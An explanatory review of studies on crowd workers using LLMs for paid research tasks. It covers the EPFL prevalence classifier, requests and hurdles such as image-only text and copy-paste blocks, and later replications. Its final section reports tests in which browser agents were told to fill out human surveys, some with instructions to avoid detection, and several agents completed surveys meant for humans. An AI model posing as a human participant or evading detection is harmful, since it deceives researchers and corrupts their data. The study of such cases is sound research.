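# Preventing LLM use in crowd work: the EPFL Data Science Lab's follow-up study

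## How many Prolific workers used LLMs in July 2023

Crowd work consists of small paid online tasks, such as surveys, labeling and writing, that many people do independently through a platform. In July 2023, a team from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, worked with co-authors at Microsoft Research and the crowd work platform Prolific to study how many Prolific workers used a large language model (LLM) for a writing task. LLMs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generate text in response to a prompt. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of workers used one when given no instructions about LLMs. In a second experiment later that month, combining requests not to use LLMs with technical hurdles cut the share by nearly half but did not eliminate LLM use.

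### Why a crowd worker would use an LLM

The International Labour Organization (ILO) describes crowdwork as work that clients offer through an open call to a geographically dispersed crowd. Prolific recruits such a crowd for researchers. Amazon runs another crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk (MTurk). *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 53 had used Prolific and 47 MTurk, for tasks ranging from grading AI models' output to opinion surveys and behavioral experiments.

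These platforms pay by the task. Under its current rules, Prolific gives every participant in a study the same fixed reward, however long the work takes, and the hourly rate that researchers see is that reward divided by an estimated completion time. Someone who finishes in half the time therefore earns twice as much per hour. This matters to people who live partly on this income. In a 2017 ILO survey, summarized in the World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020), average earnings were between $2 and $6.50 an hour, and workers spent about 20 minutes of every hour on unpaid chores such as looking for the next task. Working fast also carries some risk, since Prolific lets researchers reject exceptionally fast submissions under certain conditions.

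Whether LLM use is a problem depends on what the client wants. A firm that needs a readable summary may not care whether a person wrote it, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating LLM use with cheating. But it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how people write or judge, because an LLM's answer is evidence about the LLM rather than about people. The journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), gives attitudes to climate change as an example. LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions are closer to the opinions of liberal and wealthy people and lean pro-environmental, so a survey that workers had partly filled out with LLMs could misstate public opinion.

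### The earlier study on MTurk

The EPFL group had first measured LLM use in crowd work about a month earlier, around 1 June 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had 44 MTurk workers condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They paid $1 per summary, or $15 an hour at their estimate of four minutes each. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and ran it on the 46. It flagged 21 (46%) with a cut-off at a 50% probability of LLM authorship, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off at 98%.

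The group's reported range of 33–46% runs from the estimate at a strict cut-off to the estimate at a looser one, and is easy to misread as a margin of error. The sampling error is wider, with 95% intervals of 20% to 45% at the strict cut-off and 31% to 61% at the looser one. The task page also logged keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed only five of the 46 summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labeled all five as human, which is reassuring, though five texts are a small sample.

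### The Prolific task

The follow-up used the same task with a larger sample. The task came from Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, which used it for a written version of the telephone game. The starting texts were 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. One worker shortened an abstract to 1,000 characters, another shortened that summary to 500, and so on down to 64. Control workers shortened the original abstract directly to each of these lengths, so comparing the two groups showed how much information was lost through retelling rather than shortening. The greatest losses were in the abstracts' conclusions. The experiment only works if people write the summaries themselves, so it is a fair example of research that needs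 human text.

It also produced a useful set of summaries known to be human-written, because workers wrote them years before ChatGPT existed. The EPFL group took the 724 summaries with the three longest target lengths.

On 3 July 2023, Prolific workers each received one of the 16 abstracts, with instructions to read it carefully and summarize it in at least 100 words, as if telling another person about it. The pay was £9 an hour. The researchers told workers that they expected high quality and would inspect some summaries by hand. The instructions did not mention LLMs.

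The number of workers who took part is slightly unclear. Veselovsky and colleagues report 168 in the preprint. The journal version reports 161 in the main text, with exactly the same estimates, but 168 in the methods section. The discrepancy makes no substantive difference, but 168 is more likely correct because the published raw percentage, 33.3%, matches 56 of 168 workers and can't be produced by any whole number out of 161.

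### How the classifier works

No one can directly observe LLM use in a finished text, so the result depends on a classifier that the group trained for this task. The 724 summaries from 2019 were its examples of human writing. For the LLM examples, the group gave the 16 abstracts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and collected 1,440 summaries. One prompt was a bare request to summarize, and the other was a near-copy of the workers' instructions, because the group reasonably guessed that many workers would paste those in.

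They then fine-tuned e5-base, an existing language model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its content. They used the labeled examples to adjust the model's internal weights until its output separated human summaries from LLM summaries. For a new text, the classifier returns a probability that an LLM wrote it.

The group split the 2,164 examples into 1,733 for training (653 human, 1,080 LLM) and 431 for testing (71 human, 360 LLM), then set aside 100 of the training examples at random for validation. They trained the classifier five times from different random starting points. In every run, precision was above 99%, so fewer than 1% of the texts it flagged as LLM-written were human. Recall was above 96.5%, so it missed less than 3.5% of the LLM texts. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, was above 97%.

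These scores are very good, but Veselovsky and colleagues report them for the validation texts, not the 431 test texts, and kept the run that scored best. Also, 100 validation texts would include fewer than 40 human summaries, so misjudging one would shift the false-positive rate by two or three percentage points.

### From probabilities to a prevalence

The classifier gave each Prolific summary a probability of LLM use. The group used three methods to estimate prevalence, the share of summaries that workers wrote with an LLM, from these probabilities.

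| Method | What it does | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify-and-count | Counts each summary with an LLM probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Probabilistic classify-and-count | Averages the probabilities after calibration | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Corrected classify-and-count | Adjusts the plain count for false positives and false negatives | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

The obvious method is to count the texts that a classifier labels positive, but this count inherits the classifier's bias. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that a classifier producing more false positives than false negatives will overestimate the prevalence, and one producing fewer will underestimate it.

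Averaging the probabilities avoids a hard cut-off. A summary at 60% adds 0.6 to the total and one at 95% adds 0.95. This works only if about six in ten of all texts at 60% really come from an LLM, and likewise for other probabilities. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the group used temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant that minimized the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. But they could measure accuracy only on texts of known origin, and well over half of their labeled texts came from LLMs. Probabilities that are right for such a mix will be somewhat too high for a population in which most people write for themselves.

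The third method starts from the classifier's error rates and works backwards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a classifier wrongly flags 10% of human summaries and misses 10% of LLM summaries, and that it flags 56 out of 168. Call the true share of LLM summaries *p*. The flagged share then consists of the LLM texts it catches plus the human texts it wrongly flags:

0.333 = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

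Solving for *p* gives (0.333 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.292, or 49 summaries. As a check, 90% of 49 is about 44 and 10% of the remaining 119 is about 12, which add up to the 56 flagged. If the illustrative error rates were instead 2% false positives and 30% misses, as might happen if many workers reworded what ChatGPT gave them, the same 56 flags would give an estimate of 46%. The estimate therefore depends on the error rates, which have to be determined separately from the count.

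Epidemiologists use this formula for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a rapid HIV test among pregnant women in East Africa, where it corrects a raw rate of 5.3% to 2.4%. When few people have the condition, even rare false positives make up much of the count. Edwards and colleagues also note that the error rates must be "transportable to the main study". *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) states the same assumption for classifiers, whose true-positive and false-positive rates must be identical in the training data and the new data.

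The EPFL group took its error rates from the training set. Its correction raised the estimate by only two percentage points, as would be expected if the classifier missed about 6% of LLM texts and never flagged a human one. The interval widened only slightly, by about as much as the division in the formula alone would widen it. Edwards and colleagues add terms to the variance for uncertainty about the error rates, but that uncertainty seems to have almost no effect on the Prolific estimate. The closeness of the three results is not independent confirmation, because all three start from the same classifier's judgments of the same summaries. If the classifier misjudged Prolific workers' prose, all three would be off in the same direction.

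### What the checks can and cannot settle

The task page also recorded copying and pasting, which is stronger evidence because the classifier never saw it. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had pasted text and 9% of the others. The gap is large and in the direction one would expect if workers were fetching text from ChatGPT.

Workers may also paste text for innocent reasons, such as lifting sentences from the abstract or drafting in a separate editor. The group therefore measured how much of each summary came directly from the abstract. Workers whose summaries the classifier had flagged were mostly pasting something else. Among summaries with copying, 91% of the flagged ones shared less than a fifth of their text with the abstract, compared with 71% of those labeled human. None of the flagged summaries shared more than 40%, while five of the human-labeled ones shared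 more than half.

The 9% is harder to interpret. Since 53% of workers pasted, it represents about seven summaries. The workers may have retyped an LLM's answer from another window or written every word themselves. If all seven were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be near 9%, far above what the validation scores suggest. Correcting for that rate and the 3.5% miss rate from validation would lower the estimate to about 28%. This reading is pessimistic, but the pasting data don't rule it out.

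The group also ran GPTZero, a commercial detector of LLM text, which flagged 28.5% of the summaries. An equal-weight average of the two detectors' probabilities gave 28.4%. These totals are close to 33.3%, but the detectors agreed less well on individual texts. The breakdown in the preprint's appendix suggests that both flagged about 24% of summaries and that only one flagged another 14% or so. (The printed figure for summaries flagged by both is 62%, about twice what either flagged overall, so two labels were presumably swapped.) GPTZero is also a weak check on the estimate. In the MTurk study, the same researchers tried it on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, and it recognized six.

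The study lacks a set of Prolific summaries whose origin is known. Pasting records and a second detector make it very likely that many workers used LLMs, but they don't provide the classifier's error rates on these workers, and the worked example shows how much the estimate depends on those rates. The classifier was tested on texts from known sources, and the human-written ones differed from the Prolific summaries in several ways. MTurk workers wrote them in 2019, with copy-paste disabled, to fixed lengths in characters. The two shorter lengths come to roughly 40 and 85 words, whereas the Prolific workers and one of the two LLM prompts had a minimum of 100. In training, the classifier may therefore have relied partly on differences caused by length or working conditions, which would not carry over to July 2023.

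Mixed authorship is probably the bigger gap. The training examples were all wholly human or wholly LLM-written, but a worker can easily reword ChatGPT's draft or have it polish their own. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six existing detectors on answers to three surveys. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks an LLM answer above a human one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best detector for each survey reached 0.81 to 0.93 on answers that an LLM had written outright, but only 0.64 to 0.74 on human answers that an LLM had revised. None of the six had been trained on these surveys, so the EPFL classifier may well have done better on the task it was trained for. Still, its most likely error on lightly assisted text is to miss it, which would make a third an underestimate if "use" includes that kind of help.

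The figure may not hold for other tasks, since the group picked summarization partly because it is laborious for people and easy for LLMs. In *LLM use in research*, written for Prolific, Denison (2023) objected that the task deliberately made AI use look attractive and did not represent a typical question on the platform. Prolific has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is sound, and the researchers concede much of it by calling their result a baseline for a task on which LLMs have a considerable advantage. The result also does not show that LLM use was lower on Prolific than on MTurk. At the same 50% cut-off, the two studies found 33% on Prolific and 46% on MTurk, but 46 MTurk summaries are too few to establish a difference of that size. However, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, later found a very wide gap between the two platforms.

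## Which requests and hurdles reduced LLM use

On 23 July 2023, twenty days after the prevalence study, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL gave the same summarizing task to 720 Prolific workers, at £10 an hour instead of £9. This time they tested two ways to discourage LLM use: requests, which ask workers not to use LLMs, and hurdles, which make LLMs inconvenient to use. They randomly assigned each worker to one of nine conditions, each combining one of two requests, or none, with one of two hurdles, or none.

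### The nine conditions

The requests differed only in a passage at the end of the instructions. Workers in the no-request condition read the same line about quality and manual inspection as in the first study. In the indirect request, the researchers said they wanted the best human-generated responses possible and asked workers to do their best to use their own words, even if the material was unfamiliar. In the direct request, the researchers told workers it was important not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said they would monitor for it.

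The direct request combined a prohibition with a threat of monitoring, so the experiment can't show the effect of asking alone. The indirect request has a smaller problem, because the line about inspection by hand appeared only in the no-request condition. Workers who got the indirect request didn't see this mild warning, which may make the request look less effective than it is.

One hurdle showed the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy its text. ChatGPT did not yet accept images (OpenAI announced that feature in late September 2023), so a worker who wanted its help had to retype about 400 words or extract them with another tool. The other hurdle disabled copy-paste on the task page, which also stopped workers from pasting in a finished answer. No worker faced both hurdles.

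Afterwards, all 720 participants answered three questions: whether they had used AI tools for the task, whether they knew of research on AI use among crowd workers, and how often they used ChatGPT and similar tools in daily life. The researchers promised that no answer would affect their pay or harm their Prolific accounts, even if the instructions had mentioned monitoring.

### The classifier's estimates

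The table gives the estimated prevalence of LLM use in each condition, with 95% intervals. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated each figure by averaging the calibrated LLM probabilities of the summaries in that condition, the same method that gave 35.2% in the first study. The averages in the margins are simple means of the cells.

| Request | No hurdle | No copy-paste | Abstract as image | Average |
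|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 24.4% |
| Indirect | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 22.5% |
| Direct | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 18.6% |
| Average | 26.7% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 21.8% |

The top left cell repeats the first study's design, but its estimate of LLM use is lower, at 27.6% against 35.2%. The intervals overlap, and if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten. So there is no good evidence that LLM use fell over those three weeks or that the extra £1 an hour made a difference.

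The main result is the difference between that cell and the one where workers got the direct request and saw the abstract as an image. LLM use in the second cell was 15.9%, which is 11.7 percentage points or 42% lower, a drop the researchers describe as almost half. Their intervals for the two cells don't overlap, but each cell has only about 80 workers, and a rough 95% interval for the drop is 4 to 20 points.

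Averages across conditions use more of the data than any single condition. Averaged over the three hurdle settings, the prevalence of LLM use was 24.4% with no request, 22.5% with the indirect request and 18.6% with the direct one, so the indirect request lowered it by about 2 percentage points and the direct request by about 6. In the bottom row, which averages over the three request settings, prevalence was about 8 points lower with the image and about 7 points lower with copy-paste disabled.

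The researchers estimated these effects with a linear model:

LLM probability = *b*₀ + *b*₁·indirect + *b*₂·direct + *b*₃·image + *b*₄·no copy-paste + error

Each named variable is 1 if the worker was in that condition and 0 otherwise. So *b*₀ is the expected value with no request and no hurdle, and each other coefficient is the change associated with one measure. The group left interaction terms out of the model, assuming that a hurdle takes off the same number of points whether or not the worker also got a request. They justified this with an analysis of variance, which found no statistically significant interaction.

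The table supports the assumption that the effects add up. Fitting the model to the nine cells with equal weight gives a *b*₀ of 29.3%, slightly above the observed 27.6% because the model uses every cell. Subtracting 5.8 points for the direct request and 7.6 for the image gives a prediction of about 16%, and the observed figure is 15.9%. For the direct request without copy-paste, the model predicts 16.5%, and the observed figure is 15.8%. All nine predictions are within two points of the observed figures. A researcher who combines a request with a hurdle can therefore expect roughly the sum of their effects. Measured from the fitted baseline, the direct request and the image together cut prevalence by 46%, which is closer to the paper's "almost half".

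By the classifier's estimates, three of the four effects were statistically significant, but the indirect request's was not (*p* = 0.38). Its 2-point effect and *p*-value imply a standard error of about 2 points, so the request may have done nothing or lowered LLM use by as much as 6 points. With errors of that size, the effects of the image, the copy-paste block and the direct request are too close to rank, since they lie within 2 points of one another.

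Random assignment makes these comparisons more reliable than the prevalence figures. If the classifier wrongly flags some human summaries, it should do so at about the same rate in every condition, so those errors largely cancel when one condition's figure is subtracted from another's, but not when the difference is expressed as a percentage reduction. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 9% of human summaries, the pessimistic rate that the first study's pasting data allowed. Subtracting nine points from each figure turns 27.6% and 15.9% into 18.6% and 6.9%, a reduction of 63% instead of 42%.

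This cancelling may not hold for the copy-paste block. The human summaries in the classifier's training data came from workers who also could not paste, so blocking pasting in 2023 may have made the new summaries look more like those examples, whether a person or an LLM wrote them. Workers who retype ChatGPT's answer are also likely to shorten it or add typing errors. Both effects would lower the estimated LLM use without lowering actual use, and we cannot tell from the study how much of the 7 points they explain.

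Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, stress that up to 24% of workers still used LLMs after being explicitly asked not to. This figure comes from the condition with the direct request and no hurdle. Even in the two most restrictive conditions, an estimated one in six workers or so still used LLMs.

### What workers admitted

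The group also asked workers in the follow-up survey whether they had used an LLM, and it applied two high-precision heuristics. These heuristics rarely flag workers who didn't use an LLM but miss many who did, so they give a lower bound on LLM use.

For the first heuristic, the researchers checked whether pasted text ended in four extra line breaks, which appeared when a user copied an answer from ChatGPT's website by dragging the cursor into the next text box. The second heuristic was based on speed. The researchers assumed that nobody reads faster than 400 words a minute or types faster than 80. At those speeds, reading a 400-word abstract takes one minute and typing a 100-word summary takes 75 seconds, so they counted anyone who finished in under two and a quarter minutes as an LLM user.

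| Request | No hurdle | No copy-paste | Abstract as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% / 10.9% | 4.9% / 1.2% | 10.4% / 2.6% |
| Indirect | 13.2% / 4.4% | 3.6% / 2.4% | 6.6% / 5.3% |
| Direct | 3.0% / 7.1% | 9.1% / 0.0% | 6.6% / 4.0% |

In each cell, the first figure is the share of workers who admitted using an LLM, and the second is the share the heuristics caught. The counts are small. The published percentages and intervals fit cells of 68 to 99 workers, and converting them to counts gives 57 admissions and 31 heuristic catches among the 720 workers.

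Both measures are broadly consistent with the classifier's finding that the interventions reduced LLM use. For the direct request on its own, however, self-reports show a much larger drop than the classifier does. The share of workers who admitted using an LLM fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, or from about 13 workers to 3, while the classifier's estimate fell from 27.6% to 24.0%. These are relative reductions of 81% and 13%.

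The most likely explanation is that the request changed what workers admitted more than what they did. People who have just read that AI is forbidden and that someone is watching have a reason to deny using it, whatever the survey promises about their pay. The heuristics, which don't depend on workers' honesty, fell only modestly. However, the classifier's drop of 3.6 points is imprecise. Its margin of error barely includes a drop of 12 points, about the size of the drop in admissions, so a real effect that large is unlikely but possible.

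The admission rates in the rest of that row are also unexpected. Among workers who got the direct request, they rose from 3.0% without a hurdle to 6.6% with the image and 9.1% without copy-paste, although hurdles should lower them. These rates reflect only three, five and seven admissions, so the rise may well be noise, but it is another reason not to treat self-reports as a measure of use.

Only 11 of the 31 workers whom the heuristics caught admitted using an LLM. Veselovsky and colleagues add that 31 of the 689 workers whom neither the heuristics nor the classifier had flagged also admitted it, but this can't be quite right. The 689 is 720 minus 31, so it includes everyone whom only the classifier flagged. The count of 31 admissions may still be correct for workers whom neither measure flagged. The table lists 57 admissions in total, so the other 15 would then have come from workers whom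 only the classifier flagged.

If that reading is right, the classifier wrongly labeled more than half of the self-declared users as having written their own summaries. Some of them may have used ChatGPT only to explain a medical term or polish a draft, and the classifier is likely to miss such light use.

### The figure in Prolific's guidance

In *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, Prolific advises researchers to tell participants up front that they may not use AI and why. It cites the experiment as finding that explicit instructions that gave reasons reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Both figures are lower than any in the classifier's table.

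Those numbers are the heuristics' estimates for no request and for the direct request, both without a hurdle. They correspond to about 9 of 82 workers and 7 of 99, and a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Their intervals, 4.9–18.3% and 3.0–12.1%, overlap heavily. Because the heuristics give a lower bound, their estimates are also much lower than the classifier's 27.6% and 24.0%. The pooled 6-point effect from the linear model would better support the same advice.

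Even that effect came from a different message than the sample wording Prolific offers. Prolific's sample asks for answers in the participant's own words and explains that the researchers want a genuine perspective. The workers in the experiment got no such explanation and were threatened with monitoring. The near-halving came from the direct request together with one hurdle, but Prolific credits it to the image and the copy-paste block combined, which the experiment never tried.

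Researchers rely heavily on plain instructions, so it matters how well they work. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 31 researchers had taken precautions and still found LLM text in their data. About two-thirds of them had used warnings, and a third had disabled copy-paste. Velutharambath and colleagues consider the effect of warnings hard to assess and note that a warning may give workers the idea of using an LLM.

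A warning did not reduce careless answering, a related problem, when Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024) tested it on 812 MTurk workers in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*. The result may not apply to LLM use, because workers who can't concentrate may find it harder to comply than workers who only have to avoid using ChatGPT.

Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, registered a direct test, which ran from 9 to 12 January 2026. Buschmann planned to have about 450 people write an ending to a short story, with instructions that allowed AI for a third of them, forbade it for another third and did not mention it to the rest. The comparison between the last two groups is missing from the 2023 study, but the registration gives no results. According to the registration, the design can reliably detect differences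 of 6 to 8 points, so it could easily miss an effect as small as that of the direct request.

*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a much larger planned experiment, with about 3,000 Prolific participants, that will vary pay, bonuses, technical prevention tools and sanctions independently. But the sanction combines a moral appeal with a monetary penalty, so this experiment also won't isolate the effect of asking workers not to use LLMs.

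### Who used LLMs, and how much time it saved

Of the traits measured in the follow-up survey, habit was the most strongly associated with LLM use. Workers who said they often used ChatGPT and similar tools had an estimated LLM probability 18.7 percentage points higher than those in the lowest category, more than twice the effect of any single request or hurdle. Younger workers were slightly more likely to use an LLM, by 0.18 points per year of age, so a worker of 25 would be about 3.6 points more likely to use one than a worker of 45 with similar habits. Knowing that researchers study AI use among crowd workers made no detectable difference (+1.6 points, *p* = 0.55). The results were similar for self-reported use.

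The researchers did not assign these traits at random, so the figures show which workers used LLMs but not why. Still, the size of the habit effect suggests that the 2023 baseline would not last as more people began using LLMs regularly.

In an analysis added to the journal version, Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who admitted using an LLM spent 21.9% less time on the task than those who did not. At a fixed reward, that raises hourly earnings by about 28%. The researchers suggest that workers may ignore a request not to use LLMs when they can earn more by ignoring it.

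Hurdles should weaken this incentive, and the results are consistent with that. With a hurdle, LLM users were not significantly faster by any of the three measures. With only a request, self-declared users were still significantly faster, but workers flagged by the classifier were not. The group suggests this may be because people who edit an LLM's draft take longer and are also less likely to report using one.

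This is weak evidence that hurdles remove the time saving. Only about 32 workers across the six hurdle conditions admitted LLM use, too few to detect a moderate difference, and the heuristics can't test for a time saving because they use speed to identify LLM use. LLM use also doesn't always save time. In their 2025 survey experiment, Xu and Malkin expected suspected LLM users to finish sooner, but the suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the one needed to identify LLM users by their speed.

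### Prevention makes detection harder

Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may backfire when a researcher also needs to know which workers used an LLM. Pasting is one of the best clues, and in the first study it gave the strongest independent support for the classifier's judgments. Disabling copy-paste removes that clue, and a stern request makes workers who still use an LLM less willing to admit it.

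Blocking copy-paste made LLM use harder for the heuristics to detect, because workers could no longer paste in ChatGPT's extra line breaks and had to type out even an LLM's answer at a normal speed. The heuristics caught only about 3 of the 243 workers in the conditions with the block, while the classifier still put prevalence there at roughly 20%. Most of the block's apparent success on the heuristics therefore reflects this loss of detection. Xu and Malkin had the same problem when they disabled copy-paste on MTurk. Their main test for LLM use became "inapplicable", and they had to go through the responses and logs individually.

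Researchers who block pasting can still record each attempt, which recovers some of the lost information. Rilla and colleagues did this in a Prolific study that also used bot checks, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. The record was incomplete, though, because a few participants who had not tried to copy or paste and had passed every other check still submitted identical nonsensical answers.

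## Whether the measures still worked in 2025 and 2026

Veselovsky and colleagues expected their 2023 estimates to become outdated quickly. LLM tools had just begun to read images and to work on selected text without copying or pasting. Each change weakened one of the two hurdles the group had tested. They were more confident that their general guidance would last.

Xu and Malkin came closest to a retest in July and August 2025, when they tried a request on Prolific and a copy-paste block on MTurk. They did not test showing text as an image, the measure that newer tools weaken most directly. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, still list images as a possible barrier but expect them to limit only casual use.

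### A survey about drones

Xu and Malkin, who study privacy and security, wanted a survey typical of their field rather than a task that invites LLM use. They asked 250 people in the United States how they felt about drones collecting data on them, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The basic version took about five minutes and paid $1.25.

| Platform | Version | Participants | Suspected LLM use |
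|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Baseline | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Longer (10 minutes) | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk | Baseline | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk | Copy-paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

The survey page recorded typing, tab switches, copying and pasting. Without using a classifier, the researchers flagged anyone who had copied survey text and also pasted in outside text, ignoring passages under ten words. They also flagged people who had pasted at least once per open-ended question, whose pasted text contained traces of a chatbot's interface, or who said at the end that they had used an LLM. These rules miss people who retyped an LLM's answer and can wrongly flag people who drafted in a separate editor. As in 2023, the researchers had no responses of known origin to check the flags against.

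One of their attention checks gives some indirect support. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153. But 41 of the 46 were on MTurk and 145 of the 153 were on Prolific, so part of this difference may come from the platform rather than from LLM use.

The gap between the two baselines, 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk, is far too large to be due to chance. But the 41 people on MTurk may not all have decided independently. Twenty of the MTurk participants, and none of those on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

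The 8% doesn't show that LLM use on Prolific had fallen since 2023, because the EPFL classifier's estimates of about 28% and 35% came from a different method and a task much better suited to LLMs. The nearest 2023 equivalent is probably the 10.9% that the EPFL group's high-precision heuristics caught when workers faced no request to avoid LLMs and no hurdle to using them. Xu and Malkin's consent form also told everyone that the page would record what they typed and clicked, which may have deterred some LLM use. Prolific had introduced its own check for LLM-written answers in May 2025, two months before the survey.

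### The request on Prolific

Participants in the request group first saw a page where the researchers explained that they needed the real opinions of real people. The researchers asked them not to use AI tools and to agree to complete the survey without AI. Unlike the EPFL group's direct request, this one included a reason and asked for a promise. It did not include a threat of monitoring. The rules flagged none of these 50 participants, compared with four in the baseline group.

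This looks like complete success, but four people are too few to establish it. Suppose the request did nothing and the four flagged people fell into the two groups at random. The probability that all four would land in the baseline group is the number of ways to choose four people from 50, divided by the number of ways to choose four from 100:

230,300 / 3,921,225 = 0.059

Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to about 0.12, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Xu and Malkin then corrected for having run many tests, since a researcher who runs enough of them will find something by luck. Their method, the Šidák correction, turns a *p*-value into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. They report a corrected value of .970, which implies 28 tests:

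1 − (1 − 0.1175)^28 = 0.97

The result is not significant even without the correction factor of 28, which is arguably too harsh for a hypothesis that the EPFL experiment had already supported. Even with nobody flagged after the request, the comparison could not have reached 0.05 before correction, because with 50 people per group that would have required at least six flagged people in the baseline group. The 95% intervals are about 2% to 19% for the baseline and 0% to 7% for the request, so the request may have had a large effect or none.

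Other evidence from the same months suggests that deterrence does not usually eliminate LLM use. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) logged the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. They compared each suspicious participant's keystrokes with their submitted answer. Despite deterrence measures, about 9% had submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, which may have come from an LLM or another person.

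Xu and Malkin recommend a request anyway. It costs almost nothing and tells participants what the researchers expect.

### The copy-paste block on MTurk

With copy-paste disabled, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of their MTurk participants, or 14 of 51, may have used LLMs. This is about two-thirds lower than the 83.7% baseline, but the two figures were measured differently. Copying and pasting accounted for 39 of the 41 flags in the baseline group. Without that evidence, the researchers judged responses by hand and reported only a minimum. Someone who submitted an unremarkable LLM answer would have been counted in the baseline group for pasting it, but could easily have been missed in the group that couldn't paste.

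The survey ended by asking both groups the same question about LLM use. In the baseline group, 38.8% said they had used an LLM, compared with 31.4% in the group with the block, a difference that chance could easily explain. These answers are also weak evidence, since Xu and Malkin suspect that some MTurk participants were clicking at random. But they do not support the idea that the block removed most LLM use, and some participants evidently got past it.

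The block group also gave poor answers. Fifteen of the 51 participants (29.4%) answered open-ended questions with only "yes" or "no" or with something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" for a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin conclude that people who cannot paste an LLM's answer may submit a worthless one of their own. They give no baseline figure for comparison, so the extent of the decline is unclear.

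For these reasons, Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave copy-paste enabled and record it. The EPFL results favor disabling it, which cut estimated LLM use by about 7 points. I think the platform explains most of this conflict. The EPFL group tested the block on Prolific, where most people seem willing to write for themselves, while Xu and Malkin tested it on a crowd where most people apparently intended to paste. Xu and Malkin suspect that the block would work better elsewhere, but they didn't try it on Prolific because the request had already brought suspected use there to zero.

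The block also makes more sense for researchers who can't reliably detect LLM answers than for those who plan to use pasting records to discard them.

### Surveys filled out by browser agents

Browser agents are LLM systems that operate web pages and can fill out a survey by themselves. They were not widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data, so in February 2026 the two researchers ran three of them, made by Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity, on the same survey. Each agent attempted each of three versions of the survey 30 times. In ten runs the instruction was only to fill out the survey, in ten it also included a strong opinion for or against new technology, and in ten it told the agent to avoid detection.

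| Version | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17 | 0 | 21 | 38 of 90 |
| Request not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 of 90 |
| Copy-paste disabled | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 90 |

The request worked much better on agents than anyone has shown it to work on people. Claude's completions fell from 17 to none. Perplexity still finished seven times, but each time it chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid using AI, so a researcher who read that answer would have caught all seven.

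The copy-paste block stopped Perplexity every time but had no effect on Claude, so its total is misleading. Gemini refused even the baseline survey, on the ground that the consent form called for authentic human responses.

Telling the agents to avoid detection mostly made them refuse. On the baseline survey, Claude and Perplexity together completed 15 of 20 runs with the plain instruction and 5 of 20 with the instruction to avoid detection. The agents reported LLM use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

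Xu and Malkin call these runs preliminary. Whether an agent refuses depends on how the company has trained or configured it, so an update could make it more or less likely to refuse. Participants who wanted to deceive a researcher might also choose another agent or write more elaborate instructions.

### How many people on Prolific use LLMs

Since 2023, estimates of LLM use by people on Prolific have ranged from 1% to 45%. Much of the range comes from counting different things.

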